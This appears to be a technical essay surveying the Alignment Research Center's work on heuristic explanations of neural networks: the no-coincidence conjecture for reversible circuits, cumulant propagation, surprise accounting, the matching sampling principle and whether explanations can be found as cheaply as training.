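To see how unlikely the property is, let n be 10, so that the circuit works on 30 bits. An input that ends in ten zeros has 20 free bits, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them. If the circuit shuffles strings at random, each of these inputs has a chance of 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of producing an output that ends in ten zeros. We should therefore expect about 1,024 of them to do so. The chance that none does is

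(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ e^−1024,

or about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. For general n it is about e^(−2ⁿ).

Some circuits do have the property. The simplest flips every bit, which turns the final zeros into ones. A random circuit can also have it for a less obvious reason. ARC suggests building random circuits from n² layers, each of which divides the 3n bits into random groups of three and puts each group through a random reversible gate. Suppose n = 10, and each of the hundred gates that the last bit passes through either preserves it or flips it, whatever the other bits are. If an odd number of the gates flip it, a final 0 always becomes a 1, and the circuit has the property. One three-bit gate in 35 treats a given bit this way, so the chance that all hundred do and an odd number flip it is ½ × 35⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁵⁵. That is still 10²⁹⁰ times the chance of getting the property by luck. The advice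 string only has to identify the last bit, and V can then check the hundred gates. ARC has experimented with small circuits that have the property, and reports that their structure was obvious at a glance.

When n is 10, there are more than 10^4,600 ways to choose the thousand gates, so a great many circuits should have the property by chance. But the conjecture concerns what happens as n grows. When n is 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of the size ARC suggests, and each has about a 1 in 10^455,000 chance of having the property by chance. We should therefore expect no circuit to have it by chance, and any circuit that has it should have it for a reason.

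ARC chose this property after simpler ones had failed. It first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but V could recognise nearly all of these without advice by trying a few random inputs. Many kinds of deep random circuit also give the same output on every input, so finding one that does would not be a coincidence, whereas reversible circuits can't behave this way. Testing also doesn't help with the new property once n is large, because only about one in 2ⁿ of the inputs that end in n zeros would reveal that a random circuit lacks it. ARC had earlier proved a similar conjecture about graphs that contain far more triangles than chance predicts, but it judged graphs too simple to be a serious test of the principle.

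### Why the conjecture requires less than a proof

V may accept circuits that lack the property, as long as it does so for at most 1 per cent of random circuits, whereas a proof checker must never accept a false statement.

An example from ARC shows why V needs this freedom. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. The first n bits then don't matter, so when n is 10, there are only 1,024 relevant inputs that end in ten zeros. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. About 37 per cent of these circuits therefore have the property, and the only explanation may be that the unchanged bits make it fairly likely. V has to accept all of them. If it does so because of the unchanged bits, it will also accept the other 63 per cent, which lack the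 property. That does no harm, because a random circuit hardly ever leaves its first n bits unchanged.

Complexity theory makes the difference between this and a proof precise. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and to coNP if every "no" has one. Whether a circuit has ARC's property is a coNP question, because a single offending input is enough to certify a "no". The Alignment Research Center shows that it is also as hard as any question in coNP. Take any ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit. Build a reversible circuit C whose input consists of three blocks x, y and z of n bits each. C leaves everything unchanged if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. If z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. C therefore has the property exactly when D never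 outputs 1. (ARC's footnote gives the opposite condition, evidently by a slip.)

Replacing 99 per cent with 100 per cent, so that V never accepted a circuit without the property, would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. If such a V existed, there would also be short certificates that circuits like D never output 1. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP, and so does ARC. ARC thinks that the remaining 1 per cent makes V's task much easier. For example, V could immediately accept any circuit with an unusual mix of gates, since few random circuits have one, and check only the rest.

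The conjecture follows if NP = coNP. In that case V could check certificates for the property and accept only circuits that have it, which should be far fewer than 1 per cent of random circuits. Refuting the conjecture without unproved assumptions would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP. It would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with quickly checkable answers can't be quickly solved. Whether P = NP is still an open question, so nobody has refuted ARC's conjecture in this way. A refutation that assumed NP ≠ coNP, or some standard assumption from cryptography, would be a weaker result but would damage ARC's case almost as much.

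ARC also expects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out a circuit that has the property by sheer luck. It still thinks researchers might find a specific V that very probably works. For now, then, the conjecture offers little evidence about neural networks and is mostly a precise statement of ARC's belief. ARC believes a stronger version too, in which π need be only slightly longer than the circuit, which is close to the size claim for networks.

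### A stronger version, and one for neural networks

The figure of 99 per cent is somewhat arbitrary, and de Bona (2025), in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, investigates whether it can be raised. Suppose V wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the circuits that lack the property. Because the property is as hard as any in coNP, a procedure can translate each circuit C into another circuit f(C) that lacks the property exactly when V wrongly accepts C. A new verifier can then accept C only if V accepts both C and f(C). It still accepts every circuit with the property, because C and f(C) then both have it, and it corrects a mistake whenever V rejects f(C).

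De Bona has to assume that V rejects at least a fixed fraction δ of these translations. Each round then multiplies the error rate by at most 1 − δ, so repeated rounds bring it below any chosen level. With δ at one half, ten rounds would reduce an error rate of 1 per cent to about 0.001 per cent. The verifier may need much longer advice and more time after each round, so the process does not prove NP = coNP. An ARC researcher found the stronger conjecture plausible in any case, but saw no particular reason to believe the assumption about translations. De Bona is inclined to think the original conjecture is false.

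Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, move the conjecture closer to ARC's real concern. They first needed random neural networks that behave like random functions, with almost no relation between the outputs on different inputs. For very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, they found that this depends on the activation function σ, the fixed rule that each unit applies to its total. The function must be nonlinear, and its output must average zero when its input z follows a standard bell curve:

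E[σ(z)] = 0, where z ~ N(0, 1).

The common rule of replacing negative totals with zero fails this test, because its average output is about 0.4. Its outputs are never negative, so even unrelated inputs lead to somewhat similar lists of numbers. By Dunbar and Aaronson's formula, the correlation between two uncorrelated inputs rises to 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer and to 0.49 after two, and it approaches 1 in a deep network. Subtracting 0.4 from every output solves the problem. The S-shaped function tanh already has an average output of zero, and it shrinks the correlation between two different inputs towards zero unless one is an exact multiple of the other.

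Their version of the conjecture concerns random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. A network has the new property if none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. V and π have the same roles as before. As written, this property is not rare. Each input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of making all the outputs negative, so on average one input per network does, and roughly 37 per cent of networks have no such input. V could not accept all of these networks and still reject 99 per cent of random ones. One possible repair is to consider only the first half of the outputs, so that about 2^(n/2) inputs should make them all negative.

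Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They point out that the outputs of random reversible circuits are much closer to independent than they could show for networks, which makes estimates of what would happen by chance more reliable for circuits. Their networks are also untrained, whereas ARC wants to explain what training adds.

### Doubtful cases from mathematics

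ARC's researchers have also tested the informal principle on many famous theorems and conjectures. They could nearly always find a heuristic argument that seemed about as simple as the statement, but a few cases left room for doubt. One is the Basel problem, whose solution is that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6. Another is Jacobi's four-square theorem, by which the number of ways to write n as a sum of four squares is eight times the sum of the divisors of n that are not multiples of 4. For n = 5 the divisors are 1 and 5, so there are 48 ways, counting different orders and signs separately. Both statements have proofs, so they have reasons, but the simplest reason may not be as short as the statement. Nobody can measure this without a formal language for heuristic arguments. These cases therefore bear on the size claim more than on the existence claim.

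The Hadamard conjecture is more troubling. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The conjecture is that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4, and mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true. Yet a simple calculation suggests that large ones should not exist. A grid with 100 rows has 4,950 pairs of rows, and two random rows have only an 8 per cent chance of agreeing in exactly half their places. A parity rule roughly doubles this chance for most pairs once the other conditions hold. Even so, if the pairs are otherwise independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of this size is about 10⁻⁹⁷⁰.

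Mathematicians have nevertheless constructed Hadamard matrices of size 100 and many other sizes. Their constructions explain why matrices of particular sizes exist. For instance, arranging four copies of a Hadamard matrix in a square and reversing the signs in one of them produces a Hadamard matrix of twice the size. But ARC's researchers found no simple argument that covers every multiple of 4. ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that either the conjecture is false or it has a simple explanation that nobody has found.

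When critics object that some things in mathematics are just true, ARC replies that it expects a few coincidences to happen by chance. There are 1,024 statements that take ten bits to specify. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true without any further explanation. A coincidence requires explanation only if it is much too unlikely to be expected by chance among all comparable statements. By this test, which is more exact than Gowers's appeal to natural statements, the six 9s in π require no explanation. The Hadamard conjecture still does, because it is short to state and, on the simple calculation, extremely improbable.

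### Advice without a way to find it

Even if ARC's conjecture about circuits is true, there is a large gap between it and what ARC wants to do with networks. The conjecture applies to every reversible circuit with the property, regardless of whether someone designed, trained or deliberately scrambled it. V also gives only a yes or a no, while ARC wants numerical estimates of a network's behaviour. ARC's later matching sampling principle is about how accurate those estimates can be.

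The conjecture also doesn't provide a way to find π. Trying every string of 300 bits would take 2³⁰⁰ attempts, and useful advice about a large network would be far longer. Gowers suggests that greater coincidences are, at least on average, easier to explain, which would be encouraging for the findability claim. But his evidence comes from problems that mathematicians chose to work on and, in many cases, solved. The earlier example of cubing numbers and dividing by a huge N is an exception, since nobody knows a feasible way to find the explanation without N's prime factors.

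## A working definition of explanation: predicting behaviour without sampling

ARC considers an explanation good enough if it lets an algorithm estimate a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as sampling could in the same time, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. An explanation can meet this standard even if no person understands it. Researchers can check the estimates against the network's actual average behaviour. The definition's weak point is the condition about untested inputs, which ARC has not managed to define formally.

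### Estimates that an argument can revise

The average of a product XY depends on how X and Y are related. For cases where nobody knows of any relation, Christiano, Neyman and Xu propose a default in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] E[Y].

They call this the presumption of independence. Anyone who later notices a connection between X and Y replaces the default with a better estimate.

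Such revisions can be enormous. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) estimates the number of completed Sudoku grids, in which every row, column and three-by-three block contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. If we fill the 81 cells at random, each of these 27 conditions holds about one time in a thousand. Treating them all as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 grids. Starting instead from the grids whose blocks are all valid, and treating only the rows and columns as independent, gives 15,218. The true number is about 6.67 × 10²¹. Neither estimate accounts for the fact that if three side-by-side blocks and two of the rows across them are valid, the third row must be valid too. We can account for this by counting exactly the ways to fill a strip of three blocks. If we then assume independence only between the horizontal and the vertical strips,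 the estimate is 6.66 × 10²¹.

ARC would like a single algorithm, a *heuristic estimator*, that could revise its estimate of any quantity in this way. It would take a formal description of the quantity and a list of arguments, and output a best guess. ARC illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90, because digits average 4.5. Calculating that the first digit is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5, and calculating that the second is 4 should bring it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate should be exact. A proof checker, in contrast, provides no information about a claim until it receives a complete proof.

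Christiano, Neyman and Xu list several conditions that a reasonable estimator should meet. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates. They knew of no estimator that met all the conditions. They also warn that correct arguments can make an estimate worse. Suppose A is 1 and B and C are both −1, so their sum is −1. With no arguments, the estimator should give 0 for the sum. A proof that A is 1 would change the estimate to 1, which is further from the truth. Someone who wanted a wrong estimate could choose true arguments that all shift it in the same direction, so the source of the arguments matters.

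### Following a network layer by layer

For neural networks, ARC has definite procedures for turning the presumption of independence into numbers. A very small network is enough to show how they work. Its only input, z, follows a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The first layer has two units:

h₁ = max(0, z) and h₂ = max(0, −z).

The second layer has one unit, which produces the output:

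y = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1).

The sum h₁ + h₂ equals |z|, so y is the amount by which |z| exceeds 1. The true average of y is 0.167. The procedures below don't use this shortcut, which would rarely exist in a real network.

*Mean propagation* passes only averages from layer to layer. The average of z is 0, so the estimates for h₁ and h₂ are both 0, and the estimate for y is max(0, 0 + 0 − 1) = 0.

*Covariance propagation* also tracks the variance of each unit, which measures how widely its values spread, and the covariance of each pair, which measures whether they rise and fall together. It treats the totals that reach each layer as if they followed bell curves. If a total has mean m and standard deviation s (the square root of its variance), its average after negative values become zero is

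m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left. The totals reaching h₁ and h₂ have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so h₁ and h₂ each average 0.399. Their squares average 0.5, which makes each variance 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. At least one of the two is always zero, so their product is zero and their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. The total reaching the last unit therefore has a mean of 0.399 + 0.399 − 1 = −0.202, a variance of about 0.363 and a standard deviation of about 0.603. The formula then gives 0.153 as the average of y.

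*Cumulant propagation* extends this to groups of three or more. The joint cumulant of three quantities is the part of their average product that their means and covariances do not account for:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

The third cumulant of X, Y and Z is always zero when they jointly follow a bell curve. When X, Y and Z are the same quantity, it measures how lopsided that quantity is. In the small network it is 0.3265 for h₁ or h₂ taken three times, and −0.0725 for any mixture of the two. The third cumulant of their sum is therefore κ₃ = 2 × 0.3265 − 6 × 0.0725 = 0.218. It is positive because the sum is the size of z, which has a long tail on the right. To correct for this skew, the procedure adds −κ₃ m φ(m/s) / 6s³, or about 0.013, to the previous estimate, which gives 0.165. Sampling would typically need about 90,000 runs of the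 network to get as close to the truth.

Adding further terms does not always help. Correcting for the fourth cumulant in the same way worsens the estimate, changing it to 0.158. The corrections work best when the totals already nearly follow a bell curve, as they tend to when each unit adds up many weakly related numbers.

A network with a million units has about half a trillion covariances, too many to track. In the simplest version, the explanation π is a list of the pairs that matter, and the algorithm sets every other covariance to zero. For the small network, π would contain the single pair (h₁, h₂). Without that pair, the algorithm would calculate the variance of the last total as 0.68 instead of 0.36 and estimate the average of y as 0.238.

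Setting the missing covariances to zero can also lead to impossible results. Christiano, Neyman and Xu consider three quantities X, Y and Z, each with variance 1. X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, and so do Y and Z, but the list omits the covariance of X and Z. Setting it to zero gives X − 2Y + Z a variance of −1.2, which is impossible because variances can't be negative. A better default is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the variance 0.42. Christiano, Neyman and Xu know of no efficient way to fix the same problem for larger groups of quantities.

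### Charging an explanation for its length

A complete list of a network's outputs would make perfect predictions possible, but it would hardly explain them. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* therefore scores an explanation by adding up two kinds of surprise:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Both are in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. Lower totals are better.

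The post applies this to a circuit with eight inputs that outputs 1 for all 256 input combinations. Each half of the circuit is a tree of seven AND and OR gates with NOT gates scattered among them, and one more gate combines the two results. Successive explanations score as follows.

| What the explanation contains | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
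| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss. An OR gate outputs 1 for three-quarters of random inputs, so knowing about the last gate makes the outputs much less surprising. The pattern of NOT gates takes another 15 bits to describe and reduces the total by only a fraction of a bit. But together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other. One of the halves must therefore output 1, so the final OR gate must too.

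Checking all 256 cases would also prove that the circuit always outputs 1, but each check would count as a separate coincidence, so the total would stay at 256 bits. To decide when to stop looking for further patterns, ARC suggests comparing the score with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. Here the circuit's designer chose one half at random and derived the other half from it, so there was no further pattern to find.

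The bit counts depend on what else the circuit might have been. The OR gate takes one bit if the only alternative was an equally likely AND, but four bits if it could equally have been any of the 16 functions of two inputs. This is a problem for trained networks, which have no obvious set of alternatives. ARC's later definition avoids it by limiting the length of π and comparing the estimates with those from sampling.

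### What "mechanistic" is meant to exclude

Suppose a network's input is n yes-or-no values, and an uninformative explanation gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. An algorithm runs the network on 100 inputs and gets a 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a mechanistic estimate should be 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 if n is 20. The 100 known outputs count towards the average, but they are no reason to revise the estimate for the other million or so inputs. Wu discusses the same case with a default of one half for unknown outputs, which makes the estimate 0.50005. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC expects there to be a short explanation for it, and the algorithm may answer 1 only after receiving that explanation.

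This definition excludes sampling, even though samples can be strong evidence about behaviour, because sampling would give the same answer if someone had obfuscated the network. A good estimate from sampling therefore doesn't require any knowledge of how the network works. As Christiano, Neyman and Xu put it, a run of 1s is evidence that something in the circuit causes them, but doesn't show what it is.

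Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center gives an example where the mechanistic estimate is better. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate its average over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Suppose that 1,000 randomly chosen numbers give 480 values of +1 and 520 of −1, which sum to −40. Sampling divides this sum by 1,000 and estimates −0.04. The mechanistic method is based on the presumption that the values average zero and that each gives no information about the others. The unsampled values are therefore expected to add nothing to the sum, and the estimate is −40 divided by 2³⁰, which is practically zero.

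If the values behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 in size, whereas the sampling estimate is typically off by about 0.03, so the mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times more accurate. (The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis guarantees that the average shrinks at roughly the coin-toss rate as the range grows, but it does not show that the values are independent.) If the values had some hidden bias, the mechanistic estimate could be badly wrong, as Winer accepts. ARC's position is that some argument would then reveal the bias, and that π could supply that argument.

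Both methods in this example may choose their 1,000 numbers at random. Conversely, an algorithm can avoid randomness and still fail to be mechanistic. Wu points out that someone could replace the random inputs with random-looking numbers from a fixed formula. The algorithm would then be deterministic, but it would still generalise from a few cases to all the others.

Winer openly acknowledges that ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer's working rule is never to assume that the network, its parts, or anything calculated from it behaves similarly in seen and unseen cases.

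### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center combines these ideas in the *matching sampling principle*. Write M for an architecture and M_θ for the network with weights θ, which turns an input x into a number. In a first version, the principle says that every architecture has an estimator G, and that for every θ there is an explanation π that satisfies the following conditions for every tolerance ε > 0:

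1. The length of π is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ.
2. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which means at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
3. The squared error is no larger than sampling would produce on average with 1/ε² inputs: (G(θ, π, ε) − Eₓ[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Varₓ[M_θ(x)].
4. G is mechanistic.

If ε is 0.01, for instance, G can run for about as long as 10,000 runs of the network would take. If the output is always 0 or 1, its variance is at most 0.25, so the estimate must be within 0.005 of the true average.

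This version fails because π can contain the answer. If the network's average output is 0.37, π can be the number 0.37, and G can copy it. That π is short, quick to use and perfectly accurate, but it contains nothing about the network's structure.

ARC's repair is to ask many questions instead of one. It splits the input into a context c and a remainder x, and asks for the average output over x in a randomly chosen context. Condition 3 becomes

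E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − Eₓ[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Varₓ[M_θ(c, x)]].

The explanation must be fixed before c is chosen. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ contexts, so an explanation of the permitted length could list the answers for only a tiny fraction of them. The error is an average over contexts because requiring accuracy in every context would be too strict. A context might encode an arbitrary program for the network to run, and G would then have to predict that program's behaviour without any explanation of it.

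The repair doesn't work for every network. If c is only ten bits long, the explanation of a network with a million weights has room to list all 1,024 answers. A single number is still enough if c doesn't affect the average output. The principle covers all architectures, including those where neither shortcut is possible, but meeting the error bound for one network does not by itself show that π explains anything.

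This form of the principle combines the existence and size claims. ARC also has a version in which a second program must construct π during training. That version corresponds to the findability claim.

### Two cases worked through

Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate how often it fails. ARC's example is a network that fails only when three independent one-in-a-million conditions hold together. Suppose an algorithm runs the network 100 million times and checks all three conditions each time. Each condition should occur about 100 times, give or take 10. Multiplying the three frequencies gives an estimate close to the true failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸, with a typical error of 17 per cent. Counting failures directly would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ runs to reach the same accuracy.

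This algorithm isn't fully mechanistic, because it measures how often each condition occurs by sampling. A fully mechanistic one would also have to deduce the three frequencies from the weights. The estimate also assumes that the conditions are independent. If a single cause produced all three, the network would fail once in a million runs, a trillion times as often as estimated, so π would have to identify any such cause. The principle requires far less than this algorithm achieves, because an answer of "zero" would again meet the error bound. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, but the principle does not guarantee it.

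The other case is the function of 100 yes-or-no inputs that outputs 1 on 49 per cent of their combinations, where only ten of the inputs matter. If all 100 mattered and the outputs were like coin tosses, 49 per cent would be about 20 trillion standard deviations below the expected 50 per cent. With only ten, there are 1,024 cases, and 502 of them produce a 1. Tossing 1,024 coins typically gives 512 heads, give or take 16, so the difference needs no further explanation. Once π has identified the ten inputs, G can use its running time to check cases, and it assumes that half of the unchecked cases produce a 1. For functions of this kind, the typical errors in percentage points are as follows.

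| Runs of the function | Sampling | Checking cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 1.6 |
| 512 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 0 |

With 512 runs, knowing the structure only halves the typical error. The 1,024 outputs follow no pattern, so the only way to learn them is to check each one. This is why ARC asks its estimators to match sampling in general, not to beat it by a wide margin.

### How much depends on an undefined word

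Without the requirement that G be mechanistic, the principle would be trivial, because ordinary sampling with an empty π takes the permitted time and its expected squared error is exactly the permitted error. Everything of interest in the principle therefore depends on the word "mechanistic", which nobody has defined, and a critic could fairly worry that no result could prove the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrong. If an estimator succeeds by a method that ARC dislikes, ARC can call it non-mechanistic. If a mechanistic estimator does worse than sampling, ARC can answer that π left out some of the structure, and ARC does in fact reason this way.

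Covariance propagation is already an awkward case, because it sometimes has to average over a two-dimensional bell curve, and that average has no exact formula. Wu accepts sampling here on the grounds that a two-dimensional problem is small enough to explore thoroughly. Winer's rule, taken literally, forbids it, because the rule covers anything calculated from the network as well as the network itself.

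ARC's treatment of luck is also unclear. In the example with ten relevant inputs, π isn't supposed to contain the figure of 49 per cent, because it is an accident. But suppose a training program tried many random sets of weights and kept one whose average output happened to be unusually high. ARC would then allow π to include the fact that the weights are unlucky, even though G can't check it. This is reasonable, since the training program selected for that accident. But ARC also allows it where no training took place, for a network that behaves like a random function and happens to have an average far from one half. Such an explanation nearly contains the answer, which the random contexts were supposed to prevent.

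These disputes matter less for ARC's positive results than for attempts to refute the principle. Nobody doubts that cumulant propagation is mechanistic, and researchers can measure whether it matches sampling on a given kind of network. To refute the principle, a critic would have to show that some network has no suitable π. Failing to find one would not be enough, even if "mechanistic" had a precise definition, because the principle only requires that a π exist. ARC could make its claim easier to refute by choosing one estimator and one formal language for explanations in advance. A critic could then look for a network whose behaviour no short explanation in that language captures.

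An estimator can do much better than sampling on very rare events without being mechanistic, so requiring that performance cannot replace requiring a mechanistic method. *Importance sampling*, for example, concentrates on the inputs most likely to trigger a rare event and corrects for having favoured them. When Wu tested ways of estimating the chance of rare outputs from small language models, importance sampling did better than the methods based on modelling the network's internal values. But it depends on a search to find the dangerous inputs, so it could miss a failure hidden from that search in the network's weights. ARC wants its estimates to hold up in that situation, and accuracy on networks without hidden failures cannot show whether they would.

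## Whether an explanation can be found as cheaply as the network

Developers can't use an explanation they can't find, and they are unlikely to spend much more on finding one than they spent on training the network. Paul Christiano gave the main reason for optimism in a 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center. Training is a search for good weights, so a search for an explanation no larger than the weights should take no longer than training.

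### Two searches side by side

The argument assumes that ARC has a formal definition of an explanation and a quick way to score any candidate. Finding an explanation is then a search problem, much like finding good weights. For example, GPT-3 treats "happy" and "smile" as related words, and Christiano hopes that an explanation of this would need no more numbers than GPT-3 has weights. He thinks finding any explanation is much easier than finding one people can understand.

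The argument is clearest for exhaustive search. Suppose a tiny network's weights fit into 20 bits, and a training program tries all 2²⁰ settings, about a million, and keeps the best. There are just as many possible 20-bit explanations, so a second program can try them all in about the same time, as long as scoring an explanation takes no longer than scoring a network.

Random search is a little different because it can stop early. If one setting in 1,000 is good enough, the training program will need only about 1,000 tries, but going through all the 20-bit explanations could still take a million. To be found as quickly, the explanation has to be shorter than the network, at about 10 bits. Surprise accounting gives a reason to expect an explanation this short. A property that one random network in 1,000 has accounts for about 10 bits of surprise, so a longer explanation would increase the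 total surprise. The explanation's length limit therefore depends on how much selection the training program did, and the size of the network only sets an upper limit on that selection.

Local search starts from a set of weights, tries small random changes and keeps any that lower the loss. For this case, Christiano must also assume that a good explanation at step N can be turned into a good one at step N + 1 by a change no larger than the change to the weights. If the training program tried 1,000 changes before one helped, the explaining program has time to try about 1,000 changes to the explanation.

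Gradient descent calculates the slope for every weight at once instead of using trial and error, which takes about as much computation as running the network a few times. In a network with a million weights, a random step of the same length would typically change the loss only about a thousandth as much. This efficiency leaves the explaining program almost no time for guessing, so it would have to use gradient descent too. It would then need a score that varies smoothly with the explanation, and a route to a good explanation through small improvements. The Alignment Research Center limits the length of π partly so that it can calculate slopes for π as quickly as for the weights. Christiano has no separate argument for gradient descent, but he thinks it very plausible that whatever works for local search will extend to it.

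### When a small change to the weights has large effects

The premise about single steps is easy to doubt, because changing one weight can change everything a network does. Suppose a network contains two large parts, A and B, and its output is (1 − s)A + sB, where s is a single weight. If s goes from 0 to 1, the network switches from A to B, and an explanation that covered only A would have to be completely rewritten.

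An explanation that already covered both parts would need only a new value for s. The explaining program could have recorded B's structure while training was building it. Training can build B only while s is nonzero, because otherwise B has no effect on the loss and its weights get zero gradient. If s has been 0 from the start, B is still random, and ARC doesn't expect random weights to need an explanation. The example therefore doesn't refute the premise if π describes all the structure in the network, whether or not the network is using it. Christiano wrote in a comment on *Returning to ARC* that the aim is to capture all the learned structure.

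The earlier example of cubing numbers is a harder case. Suppose the weights contain a 600-digit number N and an exponent e, and the program raises its input to the power e and outputs the remainder on division by N. If e is 1, the program returns every input below N unchanged, so different inputs below N obviously give different outputs. Changing e from 1 to 3 changes a single bit (01 to 11 in binary). With a suitable N, different inputs below N still give different outputs, but the explanation is now the two prime factors of N, and writing down even one of them takes about 1,000 bits.

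The premise is therefore false as a claim about every possible change to the weights. This matters less if the training program made N by multiplying the two primes, because the explaining program would then have access to them. If N was ready-made, training can't have selected the exponent 3 for never repeating an output, because no feasible number of test runs would show whether outputs repeat. The matching sampling principle doesn't require an estimator to determine this either, since sampling couldn't. ARC mainly needs the premise for changes that training makes because they improve behaviour that tests can measure.

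The Alignment Research Center mentions another difficulty in a footnote to its work on random networks. A network might first apply a one-way function F to its stored weights w, then use F(w) as its working weights. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and with many such functions, changing one bit of the input changes about half the output. Any small change to w would then create what is effectively a new random network, and the old explanation would no longer apply.

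However, local search would also struggle with such a network. After a million tries, the best network so far is the best of a million random ones, so each new try has about a one in a million chance of beating it, and the next improvement typically takes about another million tries. The best of a million carries about 20 bits of surprise, and there are about a million possible 20-bit explanations, so the explaining program has time to search for a new explanation from scratch before the next improvement. The premise about single steps fails in this case, but finding the explanation still takes no more computation than training. This reasoning assumes that F leaves no pattern that training could exploit, and it doesn't cover training programs that contain deliberately obfuscated parts.

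The Alignment Research Center (ARC) raised the one-way function as a problem for its leading idea, that π should be an *efficient compression* of the network. An efficient compression is a shorter program that rebuilds the weights in time proportional to their length. ARC hopes to find an estimator that works without advice on every network that has no such compression. For any other network, the estimator could work on the compressed version if given one. But F(w) might have a simple structure even if no short program can rebuild w, and ARC would then want to compress F(w). When ARC proposed the idea in 2025, it was unsure whether an explaining program would have time to find the compression during training.

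### Gliders and the cost of running the model

Christiano himself offered the Game of Life as a counterexample to the idea that explanations are smaller than the programs they explain, and he illustrated his solution with gliders. A glider is a group of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four generations. Gliders could explain, for example, why activity in one place tends to be followed 80 generations later by activity 20 diagonal steps away. Gliders don't appear in the rules of the game, so reading the rules is not enough to find this explanation.

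Gliders can produce a strong correlation only if they are fairly common. If every cell starts alive or dead at random, a given block of five cells by five has about a one in two million chance of containing a glider surrounded by dead cells. (Of the 2²⁵ ways to fill the block, 16 are gliders, facing in four directions at four stages of movement.) A grid of 20 million cells therefore starts with about ten isolated gliders, and more form later. Someone who examined as many random cells as the program simulates would expect to find gliders about as often as they occur in the simulation. A particular pattern of 250 cells would appear by chance at about one place in 10⁷⁵, which is far too rare to affect an average unless the game tends to produce the pattern from simpler beginnings.

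Christiano therefore revised the bound so that finding an explanation should take no more compute than finding the model *and running it*. He admitted that this leaves out many complexities. For instance, a search that finds a glider still has to identify the glider as the cause of the correlation. It also has to rule out the stationary or blinking debris that random grids mostly settle into. In 2022 ARC had found no clear counterexample to the revised bound, but it also had no strong argument that the bound holds in the worst case.

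### An explaining program for every training program

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center turned the findability claim into a definite conjecture, which it calls the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle. Write T(s) for the weights that a training program T produces from random bits s. The conjecture is that every architecture M has an estimator G, and that for every T there is an explaining program E that converts the same random bits into an explanation E(s), with

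Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

G has to be mechanistic and run as quickly as before, and its errors must satisfy

E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − Eₓ[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_{c,s}[Varₓ[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]].

The error bound now averages over training seeds as well as contexts, but is otherwise unchanged. If T and E both have unlimited time, T can find the worst possible weights and E the best possible explanation, so the conjecture becomes the original principle. ARC expects it to hold for limits on memory as well as time.

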